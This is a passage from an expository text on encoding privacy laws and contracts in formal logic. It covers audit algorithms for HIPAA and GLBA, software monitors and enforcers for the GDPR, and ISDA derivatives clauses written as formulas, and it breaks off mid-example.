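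*Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010), a companion report, gives the full formulas with the legal text and explanations in about 120 pages. It attributes the omission of the other sections to their content, not a lack of time. Section 6801 of GLBA, for example, requires government agencies to set "appropriate standards" for the security of customer records. Under a HIPAA provision, a hospital is out of compliance if it knew that a recipient of its data was engaged in a pattern of activity that breached their agreement. Neither provision regulates a particular transmission, so there is no event in the logic to attach it to. A bank that keeps its customers' files on an unprotected laptop but sends nothing to anyone therefore satisfies every formula.

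### Two policies as formulas

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, explain their method with two simplified policies modelled on HIPAA. Under the first, a hospital may send a patient's health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or with the patient's earlier consent:

always, if p sends r a message m, and m's label gives purpose u, and m's tags list data of type t about patient q, and t is a kind of health information, then (r is q's doctor and u is a kind of treatment) or (at some earlier time q consented to this disclosure)

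The second requires the records department to answer a patient's request at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days:

always, if patient q requests data of type t, then (responding is not feasible) until (within 30 days of the request, someone in the records department sends q a message containing the data)

Garg and colleagues divide the predicates into objective ones, which software can decide, and subjective ones, which a person must.

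| Basic statement | Policy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| p sends r a message | Both | Software, from the log |
| A person has a role (doctor, records staff) | Both | Software, from a database of roles |
| The label gives a purpose | First | Software, from the label |
| The tags list a type of data about a patient | First | Software, from the tags |
| This type of data is health information | First | Software, from a fixed hierarchy |
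| The patient consented | First | Software, from the log |
| The purpose is a kind of treatment | First | A person |
| The patient requested the data | Second | Software, from the log |
| The message contains the data | Second | A person |
| Responding is feasible | Second | A person |

Under the first policy, software relies on the sender's tags to determine what a message contains. Under the second, a person has to read the message, because it may be in ordinary prose.

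Consent in the first formula also never lapses. HIPAA lets patients withdraw consent, but "at some earlier time q consented" stays true after they do. The operator "since" can handle withdrawal. DeYoung and colleagues use it for GLBA's opt-out rule, which they express as a condition that the bank sent the customer a notice and the customer has not opted out since then. The notice must be at least c units of time old, so that the customer has time to reply. The statute doesn't specify a number, and the formula leaves c open.

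Real clauses are much longer than these examples. In the full encoding, one HIPAA clause on answering patients' requests contains 95 basic statements, 54 of them subjective.

### Auditing an incomplete log

A hospital's log never settles everything. It does not record beliefs or future events, and some facts may sit in another department's database. Garg and colleagues therefore give each basic statement one of three values: true, false or unknown. Their algorithm, called reduce, takes a formula and a log and works as follows:

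1. It searches the log for events that match the "if" part of the formula. There are infinitely many possible messages, but the log contains finitely many. A preliminary check rejects any formula for which the search might never end.
2. For each match, it puts the actual names and times into the rest of the formula.
3. It replaces every basic statement that the log settles with "true" or "false", and leaves the unknown ones as they are.
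4. It adds a copy of the original formula for events that have not yet appeared in the log.

The algorithm outputs a residual formula. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops, and that any later, fuller log satisfies the residual formula exactly when it satisfies the original. The residual formula contains no statement whose truth the log already determines. The proof assumes that a log only gains information, so if the hospital corrects an entry from true to false, earlier results may no longer hold.

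In their example of a violation, A sends B a message at time 7. The label gives the purpose "test", which counts as a kind of treatment, and the tags list patient C's medications. B is not C's doctor, and the log records no consent from C. An auditor runs the algorithm at time 10. The search finds one match, which leaves

(B is C's doctor and "test" is a kind of treatment) or (C consented by time 7)

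The first bracket becomes "false and true", which is false. The second is also false, so the whole formula is false and A has violated the policy. If B were C's doctor, the formula would be true.

The subjective statement about treatment made no difference here, because "false and unknown" is false. If B were C's doctor and nobody had classified the purpose "test", the residual formula would contain only the question of whether "test" counts as treatment. The finding about consent is less secure, because it depends on the assumption that the log is complete up to time 10. If C had signed a paper form that nobody entered, the software would report a violation that did not happen. Without that assumption, "C consented" would stay in the residual formula for a person to check. The program for the British Nationality Act made a similar assumption whenever it treated anything it could not prove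 as false.

The second policy leaves more for people to check. Alice requests her medical record at time 3, and the log also has entries at times 1 and 7. A first audit produces a duty to answer her by time 33. At time 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. After a second audit, an auditor still has to check three statements: that the message contains her record, that responding was not feasible at time 3, and that it was not feasible at time 7. If Bob sent the wrong message, the hospital can still comply by sending the right one before time 33, provided it could not have done so sooner.

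The formula produces a separate feasibility statement for each log entry between a request and the answer, and a real hospital's log might have thousands of such entries. An auditor would presumably settle all the statements together by asking why the answer took eight days, but the algorithm does not group them.

### The estimate for 84 clauses

The encoding of the 84 HIPAA clauses contains 881 basic statements, of which 578 are subjective. Garg and colleagues estimate that a hospital could make 402 of these checkable by software with slight effort, for instance by standardizing message formats. Software could then decide every statement in 17 clauses, at least 80% in 24 more, at least half in another 29, and none in six.

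These figures depend heavily on the 402 statements. If software could not handle those, it could fully decide only one of the 84 clauses and about a third of all the statements, according to the clause-by-clause table in the same paper. DeYoung and colleagues give examples of the work involved. A bank's lawyers can approve the text of the annual privacy notice once, and software then only has to confirm that each customer received it. A hospital can give its information desk access only to directory information, so that every disclosure from the desk has a permitted purpose. One approved patient authorization form could settle 112 of the 402 statements. These come from three clauses that depend on a valid authorization, and there are probably so many because an authorization must include a long list of items.

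The percentages give every statement the same weight, regardless of how much depends on it. For example, one clause lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. Software could decide four of the clause's six statements, or 67%. Whether the hospital suspects a crime is one of the two it could not decide, and without that condition the clause would let hospitals send the police the records of anyone who had died.

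An objective statement can also make a subjective question unnecessary. If the recipient is not a police officer, the clause fails and nobody needs to ask about suspicions. The number of questions people must answer therefore depends on which disclosures a hospital makes, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they would need real data to know how often each clause comes up. DeYoung and colleagues separately estimated the human effort per disclosure. They judged that 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses and 12 of the 15 GLBA clauses could be checked with little or no work by non-experts, while the other 37 HIPAA clauses would need medical or legal experts.

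The estimate does not measure whether the software's answers are correct. Garg and colleagues note that tags may not match what a message contains. If a sender tags a medical history as an address, the software never applies the clauses on medical histories to it. Datta and colleagues cite studies of hospital staff who looked up celebrities, relatives and neighbours out of curiosity or for use in custody disputes. Such people have a reason to mislabel what they do. Datta and colleagues criticize an earlier HIPAA checker for assuming that the stated purposes and types of information are correct, but their own formulas also rely on the sender's tags.

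The papers differ in how they establish a purpose. In the 2011 audit paper, software reads the purpose from the label, and a person decides only whether that purpose is a kind of treatment. In the overview by Datta and colleagues, a person decides what the purpose was. Suppose a celebrity's own doctor obtains old records out of curiosity and the label gives the purpose as "surgery". The 2011 method finds no violation, because surgery is a kind of treatment, while the overview's method at least gives an auditor the chance to find one.

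### A clause that refers to itself

Under section 6802(c) of GLBA, a company that receives customer data from a bank it is not affiliated with may pass the data to another unaffiliated company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The encoder therefore has to define "maysend" in terms of itself.

This can leave the definition with more than one solution. Suppose two unaffiliated banks, A and B, share a customer and have each sent the other her data. A now wants to send it to a broker, and all the other norms hold. Under the clause, each bank may send the data to the broker if the other may. The clause is therefore consistent with both transmissions being lawful and with both being unlawful. Each solution is a fixed point, meaning that applying the clause to it gives the same answers back. The least fixed point makes the fewest transmissions lawful, and the greatest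 makes the most lawful. DeYoung and colleagues chose the greatest because the formula should not forbid anything the law does not forbid.

They also found that the clause does not say when the bank's imagined disclosure happens. If that disclosure had to come before the real one, each step would go further back in time, so the circle could not arise and the two fixed points would be the same.

Writing the formula also exposed a loophole. The clause binds a company that receives data from a financial institution. If that company lawfully passes the data to a second company, the second may send it to anyone, because it did not receive the data from a financial institution. DeYoung and colleagues propose, and write a formula for, extending the clause to data that originated at a financial institution. But that would require amending the statute. Software that follows the present wording has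 to approve the second company's disclosure, although DeYoung and colleagues believe Congress meant to prevent it.

The audit algorithm leaves out fixed points, which HIPAA doesn't need. Garg and colleagues expect that adding the greatest fixed point, which GLBA needs, could take substantial work.

### Later monitors

Datta and colleagues report that they implemented reduce and ran it on simulated logs with the whole Privacy Rule. In their program, a user can mark a subjective statement as true or false. They suggest that staff could also run it before sending a message, to see which conditions they still have to check.

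Auditors cannot check everything, so the same researchers designed a second algorithm to divide the auditors' time. In each round of audits, it chooses how many accesses of each type to inspect, such as accesses to celebrities' records and to other patients' records. This means that no person ever reviews some of the residual formulas. The algorithm then shifts towards the choices that have led to lower losses, which include both the cost of inspections and the damage from violations. With N possible choices and T rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most about 2√(2 ln N / T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

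*Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, presents précis, a monitor designed for speed. While reduce searches the stored log again for each check, précis keeps summaries of past events and updates them as new events arrive. The technique comes partly from David Basin and colleagues in Zurich. On selected HIPAA clauses, précis ran 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a version that searched the log like reduce, and on selected GLBA clauses up to 1.5 times as fast. But it requires complete information about every recorded moment. It has no value for "unknown", so someone must answer the subjective questions before it runs.

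These tests used artificial logs. They show that the algorithms can keep up with many events, but not how many questions a hospital's auditors would face or how well they would answer them. Hospitals could already buy software such as FairWarning, which, according to Garg and colleagues, flags suspicious accesses but doesn't help decide which ones break the law.

### Who decides the open-textured terms

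For some terms, leaving the decision to a person preserves the law well. The second policy didn't need to define "feasible" in days or staff hours. The term stays open until a case arises, and the auditor then gets a question about a particular patient and date. With the slight effort that Garg and colleagues assume, 176 of HIPAA's 881 statements would still need a person to decide them.

Even then, the person who answers may not be the person whose belief matters under the law. The clause on suspicious deaths depends on what the hospital suspected when it told the police. An auditor who decides months later whether the hospital had that suspicion is judging someone else's state of mind, often a colleague's. Datta and colleagues consider letting software infer some beliefs from signed statements. If a patient certifies that a crime caused her injuries, the software would treat others as justified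 in believing it. This would save work, but it would also record a clinician as believing the patient even if the clinician had seen the injuries and did not believe her.

The 402 statements that better forms and labels would make checkable still involve judgment, but the people who design the forms and choose the labels make that judgment once, for every later case. This works well for an annual notice, which is the same for every customer, but less well for the purpose of a disclosure, which can differ each time.

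Philip Leith's objection to the British Nationality Act program applies to the remaining 303 statements, which were objective from the start. Software checks a database of roles to decide whether someone is the patient's doctor. A doctor who covers a colleague's night shift may not be listed there, though most people would say that she is the patient's doctor that night. If she receives the patient's records without recorded consent, the algorithm reports a violation. No one reviews the case first, because the algorithm leaves to people only what the log marks as unknown, and her role is not marked that way. A hospital could let auditors overrule the database, but they would first have to notice the error.

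## The GDPR checked and enforced by software

The researchers who encoded HIPAA kept the law's open questions in their formulas as subjective predicates and left a person to answer them. Researchers who built monitors for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly removed such questions so that software could decide everything that remained. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles data about people in the EU. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

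### Sorting the 99 articles

In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) searched the regulation for duties that link one observable action to another, such as a request and a reply. An article is in the table's last row if they encoded any part of it.

| Group | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Legal framework, such as supervisory authorities and penalties | 1–4, 23, 51–84, 92–99 | 47 |
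| Duties of the organisation that don't concern particular uses of data, such as appointing a data protection officer | 24–29, 31–50, 85–91 | 33 |
| Duties whose content a person must judge, such as giving information in clear language | 8, 10–12, 14, 16, 19, 20, 22, 30 | 10 |
| Encoded at least in part | 5–7, 13, 15, 17, 18, 21 | 8 |

Article 9, on sensitive data such as health records, appears in none of their groups.

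Some of these boundaries reflect what seemed worth automating. Article 33 gives a controller 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities, a deadline of the same form as the AI Act's 15-day limit. Arfelt and colleagues left it out because breaches do not happen at scale. They also classed the rights to correct one's data and to take it elsewhere (Articles 16 and 20) as requiring human judgment, but two of the later encodings from ETH Zurich cover one or both.

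Their eleven formulas use metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means the formulas have variables for people and data, so one formula covers every customer. A program called MonPoly takes a formula and a log of time-stamped events and lists the moments at which the formula is false. MonPoly has no value for "unknown" and treats an event missing from the log as one that didn't happen.

Arfelt and colleagues split an audit between people, who judge the content of a sample of the controller's messages, and the software MonPoly, which checks that a message went out every time the law required one. Article 13(1), for example, requires a controller to tell people certain things when it collects their data. The formula for this article requires only that the controller sent them a message, so a blank email would satisfy it.

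### Consent or a claimed ground

Article 6(1) lists six grounds for using personal data, and at least one must apply. Consent is one of them. Another is that the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person. Arfelt and colleagues gave consent its own predicate, because people can withdraw it, and merged the other five grounds into a single predicate. Their formula amounts to

always, if the controller uses data of type t about person q, then by that time (q has consented to the use of type t) or (the controller has claimed a legal ground for using type t about q)

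Suppose a shop uses Anna's phone number on 5 March. MonPoly searches the log up to that moment for her consent to its use, or for the shop's claim of a legal ground. If it finds neither, it reports a violation on 5 March.

The law requires a ground that actually applies, but the formula checks only that the controller claimed one. Arfelt and colleagues say they cannot verify that a claim would hold up in court. Courts and regulators do reject such claims. In January 2023, the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €390 million, partly because Meta had relied on its contracts with users to justify personalised advertising, although a log that listed "contract" as the ground for every user would have satisfied the formula.

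The formula also leaves out the purpose of the use, although consent under Article 6(1) is for "specific purposes". If Anna agreed to texts from the shop about a delivery, the formula also allows the shop to text her advertisements.

Like the simplified HIPAA policy on disclosures, the Article 6(1) formula stays true after a person withdraws consent. Arfelt and colleagues therefore used "since" in another formula for Article 7(3), which gives people the right to withdraw:

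always, if the controller uses data of type t about person q, then (the controller has at some time claimed a legal ground for using type t about q) or (q has consented to the use of type t and has not withdrawn consent since)

But a claimed ground never lapses in either formula. If the shop claimed a contract as its ground when it delivered a parcel to Anna in 2019, it can keep using her number after the contract has ended and she has withdrawn her consent.

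*Breaking the illusion* (2025) encodes part of what makes consent valid. It represents the properties of a consent form as facts and the GDPR's requirements as rules in Datalog, a simplified logic programming language. Its software can therefore detect problems with the form itself, whereas MonPoly needs only an entry recording that somebody consented.

### Seventeen violations in a foundation's log

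Arfelt and colleagues tested the formulas on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants for projects in law and architecture. The log has 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. Neither consent nor a legal ground appears in the log, so the researchers first had to translate its entries into GDPR events.

| Entry in the log | What MonPoly reads |
|---|---|
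| Application received | The applicant consents to the use of the application |
| Review | The foundation uses the application |
| Approve | The foundation has a legal ground for using the applicant's account number |
| Retract application | The applicant asks the foundation to delete the application |
| Notify (rejected) | The foundation deletes the application |
| Complete | The foundation deletes the application and the account number |

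MonPoly found 17 violations almost instantly. In eight, the foundation used data without a ground under Article 6(1). In seven of these, it had an applicant's account number before it approved the grant, and in the eighth it paid out money without any recorded decision. In another eight violations, the foundation never deleted the data of applicants who withdrew soon after applying. In the last, someone recorded a final payment after marking the application complete, so the foundation seemed to be using deleted data.

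Arfelt and colleagues count all 17 as true violations by the letter of the GDPR, though they say some seem inconsequential. But the foundation had not broken the GDPR, because the log is older than the regulation. The log also contains no requests for access and no record of sharing data with others, so the test did not cover the formulas for those duties.

The researchers made most of the legal judgments in this test when they wrote the translation table. The seven early account numbers are violations only because the researchers decided that a foundation has no ground to hold one before it awards a grant. They counted a submitted application as consent because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a box. They also took "Notify (rejected)" and "Complete" as proof of deletion, so MonPoly would not detect a case where the foundation's staff sent a rejection but kept the file.

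### Mistakes in the formulas

*Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) extended this work and corrected two mistakes in it. One was that the 2019 formulas did not link each piece of data to the person the controller collected it from, so one user's consent could justify using another user's data.

The other mistake concerned Article 21(1), under which people can object to some uses of their data. The 2019 formula allowed a use if the person had not objected since the controller claimed its legal ground. A controller could therefore keep using the data by claiming the same ground again after each objection. As printed, the formula also flags every use that rests on consent alone, because it requires the controller to have claimed a ground.

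In the corrected formula, an objection to a use based on a legal ground blocks any further use of that data. The law lets a controller continue if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, but the formula has no such exception. It would also keep blocking the data even if the person later consented.

### From detecting violations to preventing them

MonPoly only monitors, but Hublet and colleagues moved on to enforcement with a program they call an enforcer. The application has to query the enforcer before each relevant action, and the enforcer returns actions that the application must drop or perform. The researchers first specify what the enforcer may do about each kind of event.

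| The enforcer may | Events |
|---|---|
| Cause them | Erasing data, correcting data, giving people access to their data, telling other controllers about an erasure |
| Block them | Using data for a purpose |
| Only observe them | Consent, withdrawal, objections and requests; collecting and sharing data; claiming a legal ground |

Before the application runs, someone must establish that the enforcer can prevent every violation by these means. No algorithm can decide this for all formulas of the logic, so the tools accept only a restricted class of formulas whose violations the enforcer can always prevent.

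An example in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, a 2025 keynote paper by Basin, Hublet and colleagues, shows most clearly why the third row is needed. If a formula requires consent before use, an enforcer can satisfy it by blocking the use. It can also satisfy it by writing a consent entry into the log whenever the application tries to use the data, even though nobody has consented. Basin and colleagues prevent this by letting the enforcer observe consent but never cause it, so it has to block any use without consent. This safeguard is in the list of permitted actions and doesn't change the formula, so a lawyer who checked only the formula would miss it.

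The enforcer cannot create a legal ground either, but in the 2023 system a developer can claim one by writing an instruction into the program, and from then on the enforcer lets the data through. Hublet and colleagues say the system is not responsible for the validity of such claims, because no one can automate that check. A company that wanted to avoid asking for consent could put the instruction before every use of the data.

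Deadlines require the enforcer to act when nothing else is happening. Under Articles 12 and 17, a controller must erase data on a valid request without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. The 2023 system used EnfPoly, a tool that responds to events as they arrive and needs formulas about the past. Hublet and colleagues wrote a "zealous" formula, which has the data erased as soon as the request arrives, and a "lazy" one, which has it erased up to 30 days later. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a tool that can also act as time passes, without waiting for an event. WhyEnf and its successor, EnfGuard, can insert an erasure just before the deadline.

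An enforcer that always waited until the last moment would satisfy the 30-day formula for every request, but it would needlessly delay each erasure by a month, which is hard to reconcile with "without undue delay". Hublet and colleagues think the zealous version may be closest to the spirit of the law, but they offer both versions because the phrase is open to interpretation. The 30-day limit is also only an approximation of one month. For example, a month from 1 February 2027 ends on 1 March, while 30 days end on 3 March.

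### Web applications and a student experiment

Hublet and colleagues tried their enforcer on a microblog, a conference management system and a health record manager. Users give consent through a browser extension and make requests on a dashboard. The system attaches an identifier to everything a user enters and keeps it attached through the program's calculations. If Anna's age goes into an average, the average carries her identifier, and the enforcer can stop the application from showing it for a purpose she has not accepted.

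The enforcer checks data only when the application outputs something, while the GDPR's definition of processing is much wider and includes storage. Hublet and colleagues argue that nothing is lost by this. Data that never affects an output can hardly be necessary, they say, so keeping it breaches the separate duty of data minimisation, which no enforcer of this kind can enforce anyway. This is a fair account of the method's limits, but the method still does not protect people whose data a company analyses and stores without showing the result to anybody.

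Basin and colleagues report an added delay of at most 15 milliseconds in an earlier version of the system and 10 in this one. In the 2023 paper, however, the 10 milliseconds cover only the calculations inside the application's environment. The system spent 70% to 90% of its time waiting for the enforcer's decisions. The total was still below 75 milliseconds for ordinary pages, which a user would barely notice.

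Hublet and colleagues used a public database of GDPR fines to estimate how much of the law they had covered. The articles that their system enforces, or at least offers a starting point for enforcing, appear in 66% of the violations listed by May 2023. They call this a rough upper limit. The share of violations that the system would have prevented is probably far lower, since a controller fined for relying on an invalid legal ground would have passed the enforcer's check by claiming that ground. The duties that the system leaves out include security, which appears in 22% of the cases, and data minimisation, which appears in 10%.

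The keynote paper also describes νActionGUI, a tool that enforces less. A developer draws a model of the application's data, lists the purposes for which the application may use each kind of data, and states which purpose each function serves. νActionGUI then generates the code that asks for consent and blocks other uses. In one example, an events website may use people's subscriptions to recommend events but not to display their profiles. If the function that displays a profile tries to read the subscriptions, it gets a default value instead. νActionGUI can only block actions, so it cannot erase data before a deadline.

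Sixty students on a graduate security course built the privacy features of this website twice, once by hand and once with νActionGUI. With the tool, they needed 33% less time and wrote one-eighth as much code, and their applications were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. The result is encouraging for νActionGUI, though students who build the same thing twice learn from the first attempt. The students did not use EnfGuard, so the result is not evidence about it. The experiment also took the list of purposes as given, but a real developer could label a function "recommendations" when it serves advertising.

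Some newer work puts the checks in the database. GDPRuler, the system in *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026), stores a policy with each piece of data and compiles the policies into checks on the operations that read, write or delete the data.

### Why one run cannot show that data was unnecessary

Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Arfelt and colleagues tried to express this as "always, if the controller collects an item of data, it eventually uses it". Like "eventually report", this formula has no deadline, so no finite log can violate it. It is also too strict, because it requires the controller to use every item it collects. An airline asks passengers for an emergency contact and, on almost every flight, deletes it unused. The airline needs the contact in case of a crash, but the log of a safe flight doesn't show that need.

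A better definition compares different possible runs of a program. Suppose a museum's website gives a discount to visitors under 26 and asks for their date of birth. Visitors aged 30 and 40 always pay the same price, so the website needs to know only whether they are under 26. The record of a single visit doesn't show this. Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty. One such requirement is that any two values a person might enter must lead to different results in at least one situation. The exact date of birth fails this test, but the emergency contact passes it because of the possible crash.

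*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) treats repeated runs of a program as one long record, so that a monitor can compare their inputs and outputs. But comparing more runs cannot prove that the difference between two input values never affects the output. The monitor in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) therefore also analyses the program's code, using a solver to check whether any possible input would make a difference. An enforcer of the kind built in Zurich checks only the current run, and Basin and colleagues list data minimisation among the problems they have yet to solve.

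The law requires that personal data be necessary for the purpose, but even a perfect analysis of the code can establish only that a program uses the data. For example, if a shop sets a different price for every birthday, the analysis would show that its program uses the full date of birth, but not whether the shop's purpose requires it.

### Encoding rival readings of the text

The formulas for MonPoly and the enforcers encode one reading of each article. The DAPRECO knowledge base, named after a University of Luxembourg project on data protection compliance, is meant to stay close to the text and keep competing readings side by side. *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic* (Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, 2020) describes its 966 formulas. Of these, 271 state obligations, 76 state permissions, and 619 are constitutive rules, which define when one thing counts as another, such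 as when processing counts as lawful. The knowledge base omits Articles 51 to 76, on supervisory authorities.

Each formula is a pair (x, y). If the pair belongs to the set of obligations, y is obligatory given x. The pairs are neither true nor false. According to Robaldo and colleagues, this family of logics solves common paradoxes of standard deontic logic. "Reified" means that the logic treats an event, such as Anna's giving consent, as a named object that other statements can refer to.

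Robaldo and colleagues store the formulas in LegalRuleML, a markup language that does no reasoning and isn't tied to a particular logic. Its tags link each predicate to an entry in PrOnto, a vocabulary of privacy terms, and each formula to the paragraph it comes from, so a lawyer who doubts a formula can check it against the source.

The encoding handles exceptions with defeasible rules, which other rules can override. Consent makes processing lawful unless the software can prove that an exception applies, and one exception covers children under 16 who use online services. Member states may lower that age to as low as 13, so the formula refers to a minimum age, which is 16 unless a national rule replaces it. An encoder can add a country by writing one new rule, without changing the others.

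For rival readings, Robaldo and colleagues invented three court rulings on whether unauthorised access to personal data is a data breach, which a processor must report to the controller:

- An Italian court holds that it is.
- A Spanish court holds that there must also be a breach of security that caused the access.
- A French court agrees with the Italian one but makes an exception for security tests.

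The knowledge base contains one or two formulas for each ruling, and LegalRuleML marks the rulings' formulas as alternatives that cannot both hold. The software assumes that unauthorised access is a breach until somebody enters a contrary ruling. This approach records a legal disagreement much better than a single formula would. But a person still has to choose which court to follow, and a processor that wants to report less will prefer the Spanish one. The encoding of the Spanish ruling is also incomplete, since it rejects the general assumption but leaves out the court's own test.

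The formulas keep open-textured words as predicates. Article 17(2), for example, requires a controller that has made data public to take "reasonable steps" to tell others about a request for erasure. Its formula contains a predicate called "reasonable", whose truth depends on later interpretation.

### What the lawyers could check

According to *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), experts wrote these formulas largely by hand, as did most others who have encoded the GDPR. That paper uses language models for the drafting instead. In *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos (2018) share Philip Leith's concern that encoders interpret the law without noticing it, for example when they decide whether a sentence states a duty or a permission. They want lawyers to check the result, but even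 computer scientists on the project needed the formulas explained repeatedly.

Bartolini and colleagues prepared three versions of the formulas for Articles 5(1)(a) and 7(1): the original LegalRuleML code with comments, an automatic translation into stilted English, and a version they rewrote by hand. They asked four legal experts, two of whom knew deontic logic, questions such as whether they could identify the formula's conclusion and whether they understood it. The two who did not know deontic logic answered "no" to every question about the code. Of all answers, 40.9% were "yes" for the automatic translation and 97.7% for the handwritten version. Bartolini and colleagues measured whether the experts felt they understood the formulas, and left the full legal validation for later.

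Lawyers later validated a small part of the knowledge base, including the formula for Article 7(1), which requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, then converted all 966 formulas into metric first-order temporal logic and found that this one was wrong. The formula applies only if the person consents at the same moment as the processing. If Anna consents on Monday and the shop uses her data on Tuesday, the shop has no duty under this formula to demonstrate her consent. Adding "at some earlier time" before the consent fixes the error.

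Hublet and colleagues blame the way the original logic represents time, which they think is too complex even for experts in that logic, and the lack of any documentation of what the predicates mean. The translations from 2018 suggest another reason. The automatic translation places the processing and the consent together "at time t1", so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake there. The handwritten translation, which the lawyers found much easier to understand, doesn't mention time, so it reads like a correct statement of Article 7(1).

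Hublet and colleagues found many similar problems in the seven articles they reviewed, but no lawyer took part in their review either. They conclude that programmers and lawyers can only assess compliance together, because programmers cannot say what the law requires and lawyers need programmers to tell them what the system does.

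## Derivatives contracts as executable terms

Unlike programmers who encode the GDPR, who must work with its existing text, the parties to a contract can change its wording. A trade body that publishes a standard contract can also redraft a clause so that software handles it more easily. Derivatives are a well-developed example. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Most privately negotiated derivatives use the Master Agreement of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry trade body.

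### What the Master Agreement does

Suppose a company has borrowed £100 million at a variable interest rate but wants a fixed one, so it agrees a swap with a bank. Every six months, the company owes the bank interest at 4% a year on £100 million, and the bank owes the company interest at the market rate on the same sum. A short document called a Confirmation records these terms. The Master Agreement supplies the general terms for all trades between the two, and a Schedule lists their changes to it. If the documents conflict, the Confirmation prevails over the Schedule, and the Schedule prevails over the Master Agreement.

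Under ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2002), which Royal Bank of Canada used for a swap as recently as June 2026, amounts due on the same day, in the same currency and under the same trade cancel out. If the market rate has been 3.4%, the company owes £2 million and the bank £1.7 million, so the company pays £0.3 million. The agreement then lists events of default, such as a failure to pay or a bankruptcy. A separate list covers termination events, for which neither party is to blame, such as a new law that makes payment illegal.

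While an event of default continues, the other party may end all the trades by giving up to 20 days' notice. Close-out follows, in which a single sum replaces everything the parties still owe each other:

amount due to the bank = value of the ended trades to the bank + unpaid sums owed to the bank − unpaid sums owed to the company

If the trades were worth £4 million to the bank and the company had missed the £0.3 million payment, the company would owe £4.3 million. If the trades were worth £4 million to the company, the bank would owe £3.7 million, even though the company had defaulted.

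### Operational and non-operational clauses

ISDA's *Smart Contracts and Distributed Ledger* (2017), a joint paper with the law firm Linklaters, sorts the clauses of a derivatives contract into two kinds. Operational clauses require a definite action at a set time or after a set event, and software can perform them. Non-operational clauses concern the wider legal relationship, such as which country's law governs the contract. The paper also classes any duty to decide something in good faith as non-operational.

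| | Net payment | Close-out valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Whoever owes more pays the difference | The party valuing the trades must "act in good faith and use commercially reasonable procedures" |
| Inputs | Two amounts, a currency and a date | Price quotations, market data, the party's own information |
| Result | One number | Any of several defensible numbers |
| Use of software | Calculates and pays | Calculates from inputs that a person has chosen |

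The close-out formula combines both kinds. Software can do the addition, but the largest figure in it is the valuation.

Clack and McGonagle (2019), in *Smart Derivatives Contracts*, found that the distinction between operational and non-operational language is a poor predictor of what is easy to automate. One operational phrase, which sets the strike price for a pair of currency options, requires a program to run a pricing model with several market inputs. By contrast, each party's statement that it is a validly existing company is non-operational, but in some countries software could check it in a public register.

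Clack and McGonagle, of University College London and ISDA, instead sort events by how hard they are to observe. Software that handles the trades can detect a missed payment directly. It needs public records to detect a company's bankruptcy, and the company's contracts with third parties to detect a default on its other loans. Events such as a change in the law are the hardest, because somebody has to work out whether the new law applies.

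ISDA and Linklaters defend leaving some terms vague, partly for Kaplow's reason that rare cases don't justify the work of writing a detailed rule. Negotiators also sometimes agree on a phrase only because each side understands it differently, and encoding it would reopen the negotiation.

### Dates that a logic has to handle

*Temporal Aspects of Smart Contracts for Financial Derivatives* (Clack and Vanca, 2018) examines what a logic would need to express the 2002 form's references to time. Some references cover an unbroken period, such as "at all times until" a certain date. Others count days, often only days when banks are open. Some dates don't exist until a party sets them. If a party replaces one early termination date with another, the software has to keep the old date and the reason for it, because other clauses may refer to them.

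A single duty also needs several dates: when it arose, when it is due, when the party performed it, any deferred due dates, and sometimes when it lapses. The formula O(pay) contains none of these. Clack and Vanca considered Ronald Lee's 1980s logic the most promising starting point because it combines duties, actions and dates. It can express that something happens at least once during a period, or throughout it. But it cannot mark a date as a business day, and it has no concise way to describe "the first Friday of every month".

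Clack and Vanca concluded that a separate logic of time would probably be unsuitable, since nearly every date in the agreement belongs to a duty, a right or an event. They listed what a combined logic should be able to express, but did not build one.

Clack and Vanca also suggest using software where the text is vague. For example, a party must give notice of most termination events "promptly", and a court would judge afterwards whether it had. They propose simulating the contract with "promptly" set to one day, then to two business days, and comparing the outcomes. Lawyers could then see whether they need to worry about the vagueness, although the simulation wouldn't settle what the word means.

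Checking the finished encoding is harder. One clause may become several formulas that are far apart in the encoding, and a lawyer will struggle to match them with the text. Two correct encodings of the same agreement may also look completely different, and Clack and Vanca know of no standard form that would make them comparable. Two banks that each wrote their own program could therefore find it hard to show that the programs are equivalent.

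### A missed payment as formulas

Under the 2002 form, a failure to pay becomes an event of default if the party has not put it right by the end of the first Local Business Day after receiving notice. With A for the company and B for the bank, the clause and its main consequences become:

1. missed(A) is true while a payment from A is overdue.
2. default(A) is true if missed(A) has held since B gave notice, and the first Local Business Day after the notice has ended.
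3. Always, if missed(A), then not O(B pays A).
4. Always, if default(A), then P(B sets an early termination date).

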